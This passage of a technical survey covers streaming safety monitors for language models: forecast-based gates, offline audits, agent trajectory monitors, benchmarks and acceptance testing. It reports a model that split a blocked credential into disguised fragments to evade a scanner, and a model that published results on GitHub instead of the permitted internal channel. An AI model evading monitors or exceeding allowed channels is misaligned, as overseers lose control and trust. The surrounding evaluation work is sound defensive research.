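FreoStream uses a forecast to decide whether a stop was a mistake. Wang and colleagues designed it to address two problems with existing gates: over-refusal, where the gate blocks sensitive but harmless material, and weakness under attack, where each token of harmful content looks harmless on its own. They handle the two problems separately.

To reduce over-refusal, a second model predicts how a flagged response will continue and can cancel the stop. With GPT-4o as the protected model, this cut the blocking of harmless material by about three quarters. With DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, it cut the rate of such blocking from 20.87% to 9.37%.

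To train the second model, the researchers collected 6,240 responses that a larger gate had flagged. GPT-4o predicted what would follow the flagged token, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the prediction with the actual text. The researchers dropped examples in which the prediction didn't match the text. This makes the remaining predictions more accurate, but it probably removes many responses that took an unexpected turn, which are the most important ones for training a monitor.

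Letting a forecast cancel a stop is also risky. Suppose the assistant has written 4719 and the second model predicts that it will add "but it expired in March". The service lets the stream continue, the assistant never adds the remark, and the user has a working code. In a case that Wang and colleagues present as a success, the second model overruled a flag on a guide to constructing a fraud scenario because the request said the purpose was educational, which a monitor cannot verify.

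The second model also takes time because it can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the release buffer has to hold whatever the protected model writes in the meantime. Wang and colleagues measured the total running time but not how much harmful text the user would see.

For weakness under attack, they train the first gate further. Let g(s) be the gradient from token-level safety labels, meaning the direction in which changing the gate's parameters affects its error on those labels most. Let g(r) be the gradient from the reasoning examples. The method keeps only the part of g(r) that lies along g(s):

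g = g(s) + λc g(s), with c = ⟨g(r), g(s)⟩ / (‖g(s)‖² + ε)

Here λ is 1 and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With GPT-4o, four attacks succeeded an average of 12.51% of the time against the full system and 17.18% against the original gate. With DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 6.35% and 8.60%. Without the extra training, the rates returned to about the original gate's levels, at 17.10% and 8.73%, so the forecast contributed almost nothing to attack resistance.

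It isn't clear that the reasoning examples contributed much either. The formula simplifies to g = (1 + λc) g(s), so as written the examples change the size of each training step but not its direction. The experiments don't include a gate given the same extra training on safety labels alone, which might have done just as well. Two of the four attacks also supplied training examples. The improvement extended to the other two, but one of them still succeeded 27.39% of the time with GPT-4o.

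### Forecast from the model's activations

*AERIC* (2026) presents a probe that makes a much shorter forecast, of whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. Its target is dialogue in which no single phrase is openly toxic, such as bad medical advice in a supportive tone. The probe combines three linear scores:

score = f − αc + βr

- f estimates whether the onset is at most 16 tokens away. It learns this from the onsets in FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built.
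- c measures evidence that the response is safe or supportive, so that emotional language alone doesn't raise an alarm.
- r measures how far the activations have moved from those of the request, in the direction that separates unsafe from safe responses to the same request.

The settings α and β control the balance, and an exponential average smooths the total. The three scores together use only 387 trained parameters.

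The label for f is 1 in the 16 tokens before the onset and at the onset itself, then returns to 0. The probe is therefore not trained to keep f high after the last digit of the door code, so if it misses the lead-up to the code, the other two scores have to keep the total up. *Kelp*, by contrast, penalises falls in the score.

AERIC's AUC was 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of context-dependent conversations, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had AUCs of 0.683 and 0.822, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These AUCs use the score at the end of the finished response, so they measure how well the probe recognises subtle harm that has already been written, not how well it predicts harm. On the harmful advice, f alone had an AUC of 0.687, and adding c raised it to 0.843.

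A separate test measures when each monitor would stop a response. The protected model first writes one answer per request without interruption, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then replay this answer to every monitor and record where each would first have fired. Using the same answer keeps luck out of the comparison, since with freshly sampled answers one monitor might get the door code and another a refusal. Anyone comparing monitors can use this method.

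The table shows the share of answers each monitor would have stopped for 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model. ShieldGemma (a guard model from Google) and WildGuard classify finished text, so the researchers ran them on the partial answer every eight tokens.

| Monitor | Stopped within 8 tokens | Stopped within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC | 57.5% | 64.4% |
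| ShieldGemma | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.7% | 10.6% |

AERIC's lead is probably much smaller than it looks. The researchers calibrated only AERIC's threshold, allowing alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in the calibration data, and ran the other monitors at their default settings. Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's stops also came within the first eight tokens, when a monitor has seen little except the request. All 320 requests are harmful, and the test counts every stop as a success even if the answer would have been safe, so a monitor that only recognised harmful requests would score very well. Replaying matched pairs would show whether AERIC does more than that.

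The evidence on speed is stronger. On 63 harmful requests, AERIC increased the average generation time by 2.34%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream increased it by 79.40%.

### How much text a forecast needs

A forecast made before the response begins depends entirely on the request, which Mishra and colleagues show is an unreliable guide. In their October 2026 study, request labels and response labels agreed on barely half of the pairs. At least 93% of the responses to requests labelled malicious were safe, so a filter that rejected all those requests would block at least 13 safe responses for each harmful one. The risk also depends on the model, with the share of harmful responses ranging from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

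Mistakes by the language model that labelled the responses can't explain the gap. Two people checked 1,050 pairs, and the model's labels matched one person's on 95.4% of them and the other's on 92.6%. The request labels matched theirs on only 61.1% and 57.4%.

Mishra and colleagues gave five classifiers a growing share of each response to measure how quickly it supplies the missing information. After 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the full text. Four of them had made most of that gain by 10%. Even Llama Guard, which does little better than chance when given only the request, reached an AUPRC of 0.78 by 30%. The researchers had trained these classifiers only on full responses, so a gate trained on prefixes might need less text.

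A builder can't turn this directly into a rule for when to check, because the length of a response isn't known while it is being generated, so a running gate has no way to detect the 30% mark. The averages are also of little use for late-onset responses. Many responses refuse or start to comply in their opening words, which makes their direction clear, but an essay on locks with the code in its last sentence has no sign of harm in its first third. Mishra and colleagues didn't run their monitor from start to finish, so they don't report how many safe responses it would stop or how much harmful text would reach the user before it stopped a harmful one.

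### Stopping a response for what it might become

A gate that acts on a forecast stops responses because of text the model hasn't written. If it stops every response with a forecast 0.3 probability of harm, and the forecasts are well calibrated, seven in ten of those responses would have been harmless. The visitor whose answer would have ended at reception gets no help, and the record contains no violation to justify the stop. These mistaken stops would mostly affect people with ordinary reasons to ask about sensitive subjects.

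Defenders of forecasting reply that a gate that waits for proof may get it only once the user has read the harmful text. Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of stopping a harmless response, and H the harm that stopping now would prevent compared with waiting for the breach. Stopping now is better when qH > (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (C + H)

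The gate should stop above 0.5 if H equals C, above 0.1 if H is nine times C, and above 0.01 if H is 99 times C.

H includes only the harm that waiting would let through. If a release buffer holds the digits until the gate detects them, H is close to zero and the gate should wait, however serious the content. Stopping on a forecast is therefore justified when the harm is severe, even a fragment is dangerous, and the service can't hold the text back long enough. Instructions for a weapon that could kill many people can meet all three conditions. An insult doesn't, and the door code usually doesn't either, because the company can change it. For the most severe categories, Mishra and colleagues suggest that a service could keep blocking requests, which means acting on the forecast before the first token.

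Very low thresholds also require accurate forecasts. If the true risk of a prefix is 1%, there is an 85% chance that all 16 sampled continuations will be harmless, which makes the training target 0. The gate can learn the difference between 1% and zero only by averaging over many similar prefixes, so an operator should check low forecasts against actual outcomes before using them to stop responses.

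When the forecast is high, a service has alternatives to stopping the response. *AERIC* warns that abrupt stops can leave confusing fragments and deny help to people who need careful support. It lists options such as asking the user a clarifying question, switching to a safer way of answering, or sending the case to a person. A service could also enlarge the release buffer while the forecast is high, so that a harmless answer is slightly delayed rather than cut off.

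## Audit finished responses and act on what is found

An offline audit checks the finished response, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of how the response will end. It can also take more time because nobody is waiting for the result, but the user already has the text by the time it starts.

### What the complete record adds

An audit of the whole conversation can put together parts that a gate had to judge one at a time, such as a door code given one digit per reply. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, compared judging frames separately with judging them together in video, where harm can lie in the order of the frames, as when a figure steps over a railing. A detector that judged each frame separately let through 8.26 harmful frames on average. A model that read several frames as a clip let through 2.35 while checking about as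 many frames.

An audit can also use a slower and stronger judge. A gate may have only a few dozen milliseconds per check, while an audit can give a large model ten seconds to reason or a human reviewer an hour. It can check claims against outside sources, for example by querying the lock system to find out whether 4719 really expired in March.

Finally, an audit can compare sessions and change an earlier verdict. One digit of a four-digit code, given on Monday, looks harmless until the other three appear on Thursday. This works only if the service still has Monday's conversation and can link it to Thursday's, so the retention period limits what an audit can find.

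### Answers that disappear from the screen

Several chat services have removed answers after showing them. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 240 politically sensitive queries to five services in March 2025, five times each. On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, an answer sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it. By then, part or all of the answer had reached the user's machine. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text sent before the withdrawal was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. These filters enforce state censorship, but withdrawing text for safety reasons would have the same limits.

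The blocking of answers was also inconsistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a query at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases. Blocking based on the request was far more consistent. A model can write a different answer each time, so a user who asks again may get one that the filter passes.

Li (2025) tested DeepSeek for the German broadcaster DW and saw it delete a 677-word answer two seconds after finishing it. The resulting article, *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, still quotes the answer. Microsoft's Copilot has done something similar, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes*. It stopped in the middle of explaining a slang word, deleted what it had written and suggested another topic. The word was only mildly rude, so this was probably a false alarm, and the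 deletion drew attention to it.

Once other people have copied a text, the service can do even less. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack. Instead, it published them on GitHub as a contribution to a public contest for training a small language model. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post contained a useful training technique, but dangerous instructions could spread the same way.

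Withdrawing the text still protects people who haven't read it, such as later visitors to a shared page. The service should also remove the text from the model's context, or the model may continue from it. In the video generators that Cao and colleagues studied, a harmful passage in the stored state makes later passages more like it.

### What each action can still prevent

| Action after the audit | What it can still prevent | What it leaves open |
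|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the answer | Reading by people who haven't seen it | Use of text that someone has read or copied |
| Block the next turn | The rest of the harmful content in this conversation | The same request in a new conversation |
| Restrict the account | Further requests from that account | Requests from other accounts |
| Alert a person | Harm outside the conversation, for example by changing the door code | Anything that happens before the person acts |
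| Add the case to the gate's training data | Similar responses to any user after the next update | All the harm in this case |

If the system only stops a response, an attacker can try again. Cao and colleagues simulated an attacker who resubmits the same request and keeps whichever video survives. Total exposure rose from 2.53 harmful frames to 8.28 when the system checked selectively, and from 0.91 to 2.34 when it checked everything. Repeated stops on one account are therefore useful evidence for an audit, but they don't prove an attack, because people also retry after a false alarm. Restricting an account is the most damaging action to take on a wrong verdict, so it needs stronger evidence than blocking one turn.

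Who to alert depends on who might be causing the harm. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. This makes sense when the model is acting against the user's wishes. If a visitor is trying to extract the door code, the alert has to go to the building's staff.

How much an audit can prevent also depends on its delay. Suppose a visitor asks for the codes to ten doors, one per request, and the assistant finishes a reply every 40 seconds. The audit of the first reply starts as soon as that reply ends, and the service blocks the conversation when the verdict arrives. If the verdict takes D seconds, the assistant will have finished ⌊D/40⌋ more replies by then, up to nine. The visitor needs at least 15 minutes from the first reply to reach any of the doors.

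| Audit delay | Further replies finished | Codes that blocking can still protect | Time left to change the codes already given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 9 | Almost 15 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 | 8 | 14 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 7 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | None |

With a five-minute delay, blocking protects only two codes, but staff still have ten minutes to change the other eight. If the operator can change a secret, alerting someone may therefore prevent more harm than blocking. Nobody can change the instructions for making a weapon, so the only way to prevent harm is to block the replies not yet given.

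The table is for a visitor who asks one question at a time. A script that sends all ten requests at once would have every code long before a one-minute audit finished. The operator can prevent this by holding each new reply to an account until the audit of the previous one is complete. Most people wouldn't notice a two-second audit, because they take longer than that to type their next message.

Blocking also comes too late for a single code split across four replies if the policy counts a breach only once the fourth digit is revealed. Even an instant audit then detects the breach only after the visitor has the whole code, and the only useful response is to change the code.

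### Why an audit run on every prefix is not a gate

Even a good audit classifier may do worse when run on every prefix to get an early verdict. This happened with the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on complete responses, mainly because of false alarms.

| Classifier | False alarms on complete responses | False alarms when run on prefixes | Harm caught on complete responses | Harm caught when run on prefixes |
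|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

False alarms at least tripled for every classifier, likely in part because training and calibration used only complete texts. A fragment like "The code for the side door is" rarely appears as an entire response, so training did not test the scores of such fragments.

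A classifier for complete texts may also rely on closing passages that a prefix doesn't yet contain, such as a remark that the code has expired.

The third reason is that errors accumulate over repeated checks, as they do for any per-token threshold. The largest classifier's results fit this explanation well. It caught more harm on prefixes and also raised more false alarms, as expected if each prefix gave it another chance to flag the response. But the experiment can't separate the three causes.

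Requiring several flags before a stop didn't solve the problem. The results in the table already use the required number, from one to ten, that Li and colleagues chose on separate validation data. Raising the score threshold might recover some of the loss, but the classifier would then miss more harm.

A slow judge is also impractical for this purpose. At ten seconds per check, it would take almost 27 minutes to check all 160 prefixes of a 160-token response one after another, but the model writes the response in two seconds.

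### Where to spend a limited number of checks

When a judge takes too much compute to run on everything, the operator has to choose what to send it. The live cascade bases this choice on a score that takes little compute, and Cao and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. Their video generator releases each 81-frame clip in seven chunks. A small network scores each chunk from the generator's internal state. If the score passes a threshold, the service holds the chunk until a video model has judged it.

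The table gives the exposure in harmful frames. In the second test, the researchers replaced the request while the video was running, so a filter on the opening request would not have received the new one.

| Which chunks the judge checks | Main test | Request changed midway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 10.93 |
| Random chunks, at a similar cost | 37.20 | 9.66 |
| Chunks that the cheap score selects | 2.35 | 6.63 |
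| Every chunk | 0.91 | 1.48 |

In the main test, selective checking removed 95% of the exposure, and the judge processed an average of 5.3 frames on harmless clips instead of 80.1. When the request changed midway, selective checking removed only 39%. Checking every chunk still removed 86%, so the judge could detect most of the harm, but the lightweight score often failed to trigger it. Cao and colleagues explain that the generator's stored state still held the harmless opening after the picture had changed. Exposure without a defence was lower in this second test, partly because only about a third of the changes to unsafe requests produced any harm.

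The main test was also easy, because its unsafe requests named the harm openly. A filter that read only the requests blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe ones. The second test is closer to a late-onset response, and it suggests that an operator shouldn't rely only on a slow-reacting score to decide when to check. The operator could also check automatically whenever the request changes.

A human reviewer's time poses the same problem. Suppose staff can read 50 of the day's 10,000 conversations, and ten of the 10,000 are harmful. If they pick 50 at random, they find one harmful conversation about every 20 days. If they read the 50 that a score ranks highest, and six of the ten are among them, they find six a day. But nobody reads the other four, so the ranking never gets better at catching them.

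If five of the 50 places are reserved for random picks, and four harmful conversations a day fall outside the ranked picks, the random picks would find only about one every 16 months. It would probably be better to fill those five places with conversations where the score is likely to be unreliable, such as very long ones. Staff should also prioritize conversations that are still going on, because an early verdict can still prevent harm.

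### Monitor sequences of actions

An agent is a model that uses tools, so it can do harm by acting as well as by writing. Checking each action separately can miss harm spread across several actions, just as checking each reply separately can miss harm spread across several replies. OpenAI reports that a scanner once blocked a long-running model after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments, so the scanner never found it whole. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the sequence of actions so far).

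To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no counts or false-alarm rate, and it warns that the model may not have misbehaved in the same way in the replays. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor works, though the original incident is good evidence that single-action checks can fail.

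An agent takes far fewer actions than it writes tokens, so a slow judge can read the record before each important action and block the action if necessary. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested such a system on recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. Rules that need little compute select the actions to audit. Some match a single action, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model then reads the recent record and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags a run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones.

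| Method | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Audit selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Audit selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned system made about 71% fewer audit calls than a full audit of every action, but it detected seven fewer of the 81 unsafe runs. Only the full audit caught ten of the runs, and only the tuned system caught three. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The false-alarm rates correspond to eight and four of 68 safe runs, too few to establish a difference.

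Zhang and colleagues examined the ten runs that only the full audit caught. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the record identified only by number, so the rules couldn't detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the judge read the relevant actions but its verdicts were too mild to flag the run. An operator can fix the first kind of failure with better records or rules, but the second requires a better judge.

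The 72.8% also depends on Zhang and colleagues counting the judge's refusals as detections. The judge, a commercial model with its own safeguards, sometimes refused an audit request, mostly when the record contained harmful material. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rest on refusals alone. Without refusal-only detections, its detection rate would be at least 55.6%, and the full audit's would be at least 64.2%. Flagging a run when the judge refuses is a sensible precaution, but an operator should count these flags separately, because a change in the provider's safeguards could remove them.

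These runs also show that suspicious labels can accumulate when a response is checked many times. The rule about three suspicious labels accounts for three of the full audit's eight false alarms, but only one of the tuned system's four. However, the rule also detects a good deal of real harm, and dropping it would lower the full audit's detection rate to 61.7%.

### Return the findings to the gate

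Developers can use the cases an audit finds to improve both the gate's training and its tests. OpenAI built new evaluations from incidents it had observed, and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. Training and testing need different cases, because a gate will tend to do well on cases it was trained on even if it has learned nothing that applies to others.

Zhang and colleagues' tuning shows how far results can differ on new cases. In each of five rounds, a language model received examples of missed harm and false alarms and revised both the selection rules and the judge's instructions. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved

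J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / original audit cost)

On the 80 runs used for tuning, detection rose from 47.5% to 95%, while false alarms rose only from 5% to 7.5%. On 74 validation runs, detection rose from 31.7% to 78%, but false alarms doubled from 12.1% to 24.2%. The false alarm rate in the final test was much lower, at 5.9%, but the validation and test sets both contain few safe runs. Across those two sets, the tuned system raised 12 false alarms on 101 safe runs, or about 12%, which is probably a better guide than either rate alone.

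Before a case enters the gate's training data, someone has to mark where the harm begins, because a verdict on the finished text doesn't include that point. Each harmful case also needs a matching safe response.

The audit should also find the gate's false alarms, which requires letting a sample of stopped responses finish where users can't see them. Otherwise the gate is updated only on harm it missed, and each update makes it more likely to stop responses.

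## Test whether the gate holds

Retraining a gate, moving its threshold or attaching it to a different model may change where it stops responses. Each new version therefore needs an acceptance test, a fixed series of checks it must pass before it goes live. The checks below start with those that are easiest to run and most controlled, so that a bad gate fails before anyone spends weeks attacking it.

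1. Run the gate on responses with known onsets, and record where it stops each one.
2. Run it on safe continuations of the same openings, where it should stop nothing.
3. Attach it to the protected model and let the model write new responses.
4. Run it on ordinary traffic and count the false alarms.
5. Have people who know how the defence works try to get past it.

The operator should write down a pass mark for each check before seeing any results.

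### Why a good F1 can hide a bad gate

Most published comparisons rank gates by an F1 based on one verdict per response, which ignores when the gate fires. Some papers take that verdict from the score at the end of the response, when it is too late for a live gate to stop any of it.

Two gates can have nearly the same F1 on finished responses but catch very different shares of unsafe responses during streaming. *Run One, Get Two* compares two versions of its gate, ToRA, one trained with a label only at the end of each response and the other with labels at 128 earlier positions as well. Both had an F1 of about 81.5 on finished responses. When any token could stop the response, with the threshold set to flag 5% of safe responses, the first version caught 19.9% of unsafe responses and the second caught 83.5%. The first version's untrained scores in the middle of safe responses were probably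 high, which would have forced the threshold up. *Kelp* found a similar gap between two probes with almost the same F1 on finished responses.

A test set with few late-onset responses can also hide a gate that misses them.

### Responses with known onsets

Exact onsets are easy to produce when the harm is leaking a secret. The builder writes the door code into test responses at chosen positions, and the onset is the last digit, because the response has not given the whole code until then. For most other harms, a person or a judge model has to decide where the response breaks the policy.

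SingStreamBench, from the *SingProbe Technical Report*, is the most careful public attempt at this. A team at the Chinese company Ant Group built it from requests and responses in existing safety datasets, keeping only those whose labels three language models all accepted. The team then created variants in six tiers.

| Tier | Request | Response | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | The gate is weak even on ordinary examples |
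| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | The gate reacts to the request |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, then a safe continuation | The gate reacts to the opening |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then the unsafe response | A harmless opening delays or prevents detection |
| 4 | Original, with background text in front | Original unsafe response | Extra context in the request confuses the gate |
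| 5 | One unsafe question among several | Safe text, then the unsafe answer | The gate fails when both request and response are complex |

After each sentence of a response, a judge model labels all the text so far. The benchmark puts the onset at the start of the sentence that made the text unsafe. The core set has 210 examples checked by hand, and a larger set has 2,428.

Marking the onset at the start of the sentence makes a precise gate look slightly later than it is. In "The code for the side door is 4719", the benchmark would put the onset at "The", so a gate that waits for the digits appears late. *Predict, Don't React* avoids using sentence starts as onsets because an unsafe sentence usually opens with neutral words.

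The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives two AUCs for each gate. The token-level AUC compares the scores of individual tokens, and the response-level AUC compares the highest score from each response. The averages in the table cover FineHarm, SingStreamBench and the larger set.

| Gate | Token AUC, FineHarm | Token AUC, SingStreamBench | Token AUC, larger set | Average token AUC | Average response AUC |
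|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict mode | 0.954 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.964 |
| Probe with equal token weights | 0.947 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.974 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' method | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| *Kelp* | 0.951 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.991 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.948 | 0.989 |

The five gates score within 0.009 of each other on FineHarm, so that dataset hardly separates them, but the gap between best and worst on SingStreamBench is 0.07. *Kelp* has the best response-level average, so a builder who looked only at the last column would choose it. It recognises harmful responses very well but is worse than SingProbe at locating the harm, trailing it by 0.029 at the token level.

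The comparison may favor SingProbe because its developers built the benchmark and reproduced the three rival probe methods themselves, although they gave every probe the same training data and base model. Even so, SingProbe beats their version of Cunningham and colleagues' method only on the 210-example set and is slightly behind on the other two. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on different data, which may explain part of its deficit.

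*Run One, Get Two* retested small versions of SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream and found that their ranking depends on the test. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe had a response-level AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On 813 unsafe responses from Qwen3Guard's own test set, with a 5% false-alarm budget, SingProbe caught 71.8% and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7%. The paper notes that the same language model annotated SingStreamBench's onsets and SingProbe's training data. Onsets don't affect response-level AUC, but that model also helped check the response labels. Each gate did better on its own developers' test, which is a good reason for an operator to build a separate test.

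A high AUC also doesn't mean that a gate is ready to use. With a token-level AUC of 0.96, a random harmless token still outscores a random harmful one 4% of the time, and a harmless response may contain hundreds of tokens. If the 210 examples were spread evenly over the tiers, each tier would have 35, and a gate with no errors on 35 examples could still have a true error rate of about 8%.

### What a timing comparison has to measure

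Fang and colleagues tested NExT-Guard's timing on the 300 responses in which people had marked the first harmful token. For each gate, they recorded the position of the first stop as a share of the response's length. Two gates trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter monitor, stopped near the beginning far more often than the human annotators marked the first harmful token there. NExT-Guard's stops followed the human marks closely.

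This is fair evidence that the two trained gates often fire before the harm appears. It's weaker evidence that NExT-Guard fires at the right moment, because the comparison is between distributions rather than individual responses. Suppose half of the responses turn harmful a fifth of the way through and half turn harmful four fifths of the way through. A gate that stopped the first group at four fifths and the second group at one fifth would be wrong on every response but still match the human distribution perfectly.

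The size of the error is also unclear when positions are given as a share of the response's length. A gap of 5% is three tokens in a 60-token answer and 100 tokens in a 2,000-token one. For each response, a test should subtract the token position where the harm begins from the position where the gate stops the response. The gates also ran at their default settings, so some of the early stops may reflect a low threshold. Calibrating every gate to the same false-alarm rate would remove that explanation.

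### Safe continuations of the same openings

A stop before the onset might be a good forecast or a lucky guess, and the first check can't show which. The second check uses the same request and opening, but the response continues safely, as in Tier 2 of SingStreamBench. If the gate stops the harmful version within the shared opening, it must also stop the safe version at the same token, and that second stop is a false alarm.

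For the door code, the builder can cut each test response just before the first digit and have the protected model write a new ending that directs the visitor to reception. If the gate stops the original response partway through the digits, it does so before the onset but after the text the two versions share, so the same stop doesn't cause a false alarm on the harmless version. The check also exposes gates that base their decisions mostly on the request, like the base guard of Lenin and colleagues, which got only 13.9% of matched pairs right. A forecasting gate will fail some of these pairs by design, so its operator has to decide in advance how many failures are acceptable.

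### Live generation by the protected model

The first two checks replay existing text. *Kelp* argues that such text often comes from older models or people, so it can't show how much harm a gate would prevent in the model it protects. That model may comply less often, write a longer preamble, refuse in different words, or split the text into different tokens.

*Kelp* introduces StreamGuardBench, which addresses this by having each protected model write its own responses. It contains 268,000 request-response pairs from nine open models, five listed as text models and five as models that also read images (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is on both lists). The requests come from four safety datasets, and a language model labelled most of the responses. When the researchers trained a *Kelp* probe for each text model, the F1 on the WildGuard requests, with any token able to stop the response, ranged from 0.770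 for InternLM3-8B to 0.833 for Qwen3-8B. A result for one protected model is therefore only a rough guide to the result for another.

StreamGuardBench has one label per response, so it can't measure how long a monitor takes to flag harmful content after it appears. The models that generated the responses always chose the most likely next token, so each gave only one response per request. A live service usually samples its tokens, so it may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. Operators should collect several responses to each request, using the live service's settings.

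A live test can measure how often users still get harmful responses, which is the outcome that matters most. *Kelp* reports that harmful responses fell from 16.5% without a defence to 2.0% when any token could trigger the probe, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. But the researchers replaced each flagged response entirely with a refusal, so a probe that flagged a harmful response only at its last token would count as a complete success, even though a streaming user would have read nearly all of it.

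New responses also come without labels, so the *SingProbe Technical Report* scored each of four detectors against the majority vote of the other three. With the larger of its two protected models, SingProbe had the best average F1, 0.645, well below its 0.873 on existing labelled responses. With the smaller one, it had the worst average F1 of the four. These scores measure agreement, so a detector scores lower when it correctly flags something the others miss. It's better to have people label every response that any detector flags, along with a random sample of the rest.

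Accuracy is of little use here because so few responses are harmful. On one set of requests in that test, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B both had 98.7% accuracy, but their F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.26.

The operator also shouldn't assume that a harmful request produced a harmful response. In the video experiments of Cao and colleagues, 82 of the 374 streams from unsafe requests never turned harmful, so a test shouldn't count stopping those 82 as a success.

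The live check should run twice. In the first run, the gate only records its scores, so every response finishes and people can mark where the harmful content begins. In the second, the gate can stop the stream, and the test records what the user's device receives. The second run would catch faults like the one at Anthropic that delivered up to 128 tokens after a flag.

### False alarms on ordinary traffic

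False-alarm rates depend heavily on which safe responses the tester chooses. The *SingProbe Technical Report* ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode on answers to maths problems, programming tasks and general questions. The gate flagged an average of 0.06% of them. In *Predict, Don't React*, the same gate flagged 4.6% of safe answers to alarming requests. Neither figure predicts the rate in a service whose users ask about both recipes and medicines. An acceptance report should give one rate for a random sample of the service's own traffic and another for harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

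A threshold set on one collection of safe text may also fail on another. *Run One, Get Two* set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of its validation responses. On safe responses held out from a single dataset, Qwen3Guard-Stream then flagged 8.6% and ToRA 8.3%, while SingProbe stayed within the limit at 4.8%. When the limit was 1%, all three exceeded it, flagging 1.3% to 1.9%.

Low rates measured on small samples look more certain than they are. Cao and colleagues had 225 harmless streams, so one interruption is a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 2.47%. To be 95% confident that a gate stops fewer than one in 1,000 harmless responses, an operator needs almost 3,000 harmless responses to pass without a false alarm.

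### The figures to report

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall by onset position | The share of harmful responses caught, separately for early, middle and late onsets |
| Delay after onset | The tokens between the onset and the stop, for responses stopped after the onset |
| Exposure | The harmful tokens that reach the user, averaged over all harmful responses, including missed ones |
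| Early stops | The share of harmful responses stopped before the onset |
| False alarms per response | The share of safe responses that the gate stops at any point |
| Results by language and length | All of the above for each language, and for short and long responses |

Exposure includes responses the monitor missed, which delay leaves out. A report should say whether exposure counts only the harmful content or everything after the onset. In Cao and colleagues' videos without a defence, exposure is 46.25 frames when counting only harmful frames and 53.53, about 16% more, when counting every frame after the onset.

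Early stops need their own row because they raise recall. In *Run One, Get Two*, with false alarms capped at 1%, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught slightly more unsafe responses than ToRA, but its first flag fell inside the marked passage in 43.3% of responses, compared with 50.2% for ToRA.

An average over languages can hide a failure in one of them. If a gate catches 85% of harmful responses in 16 languages and 20% in the seventeenth, its average is still 81%. Delays measured in tokens are hard to compare across gates, since each gate may split the same text into different tokens. *Predict, Don't React* converts all positions to one model's tokens, and counting characters would work too.

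### Two gates with the same F1

Suppose an operator tests two gates on 500 harmful and 500 safe responses. In 400 of the harmful responses, the harm starts within the first 20 tokens. In the other 100, it starts after token 200 and continues for 100 tokens. Of the safe responses, 100 have the same openings as these late-onset responses but continue safely. Both gates catch 450 harmful responses and stop 15 safe ones, so both have an F1 of 0.933. The service has a 40-token release buffer, and the model writes 20 tokens while each check runs.

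| Measure | Pass mark | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | None | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Recall, early onset | At least 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Recall, late onset | At least 80% | 58% | 90% |
| Early stops in the 100 late-onset responses | At most 5 | 12 | 2 |
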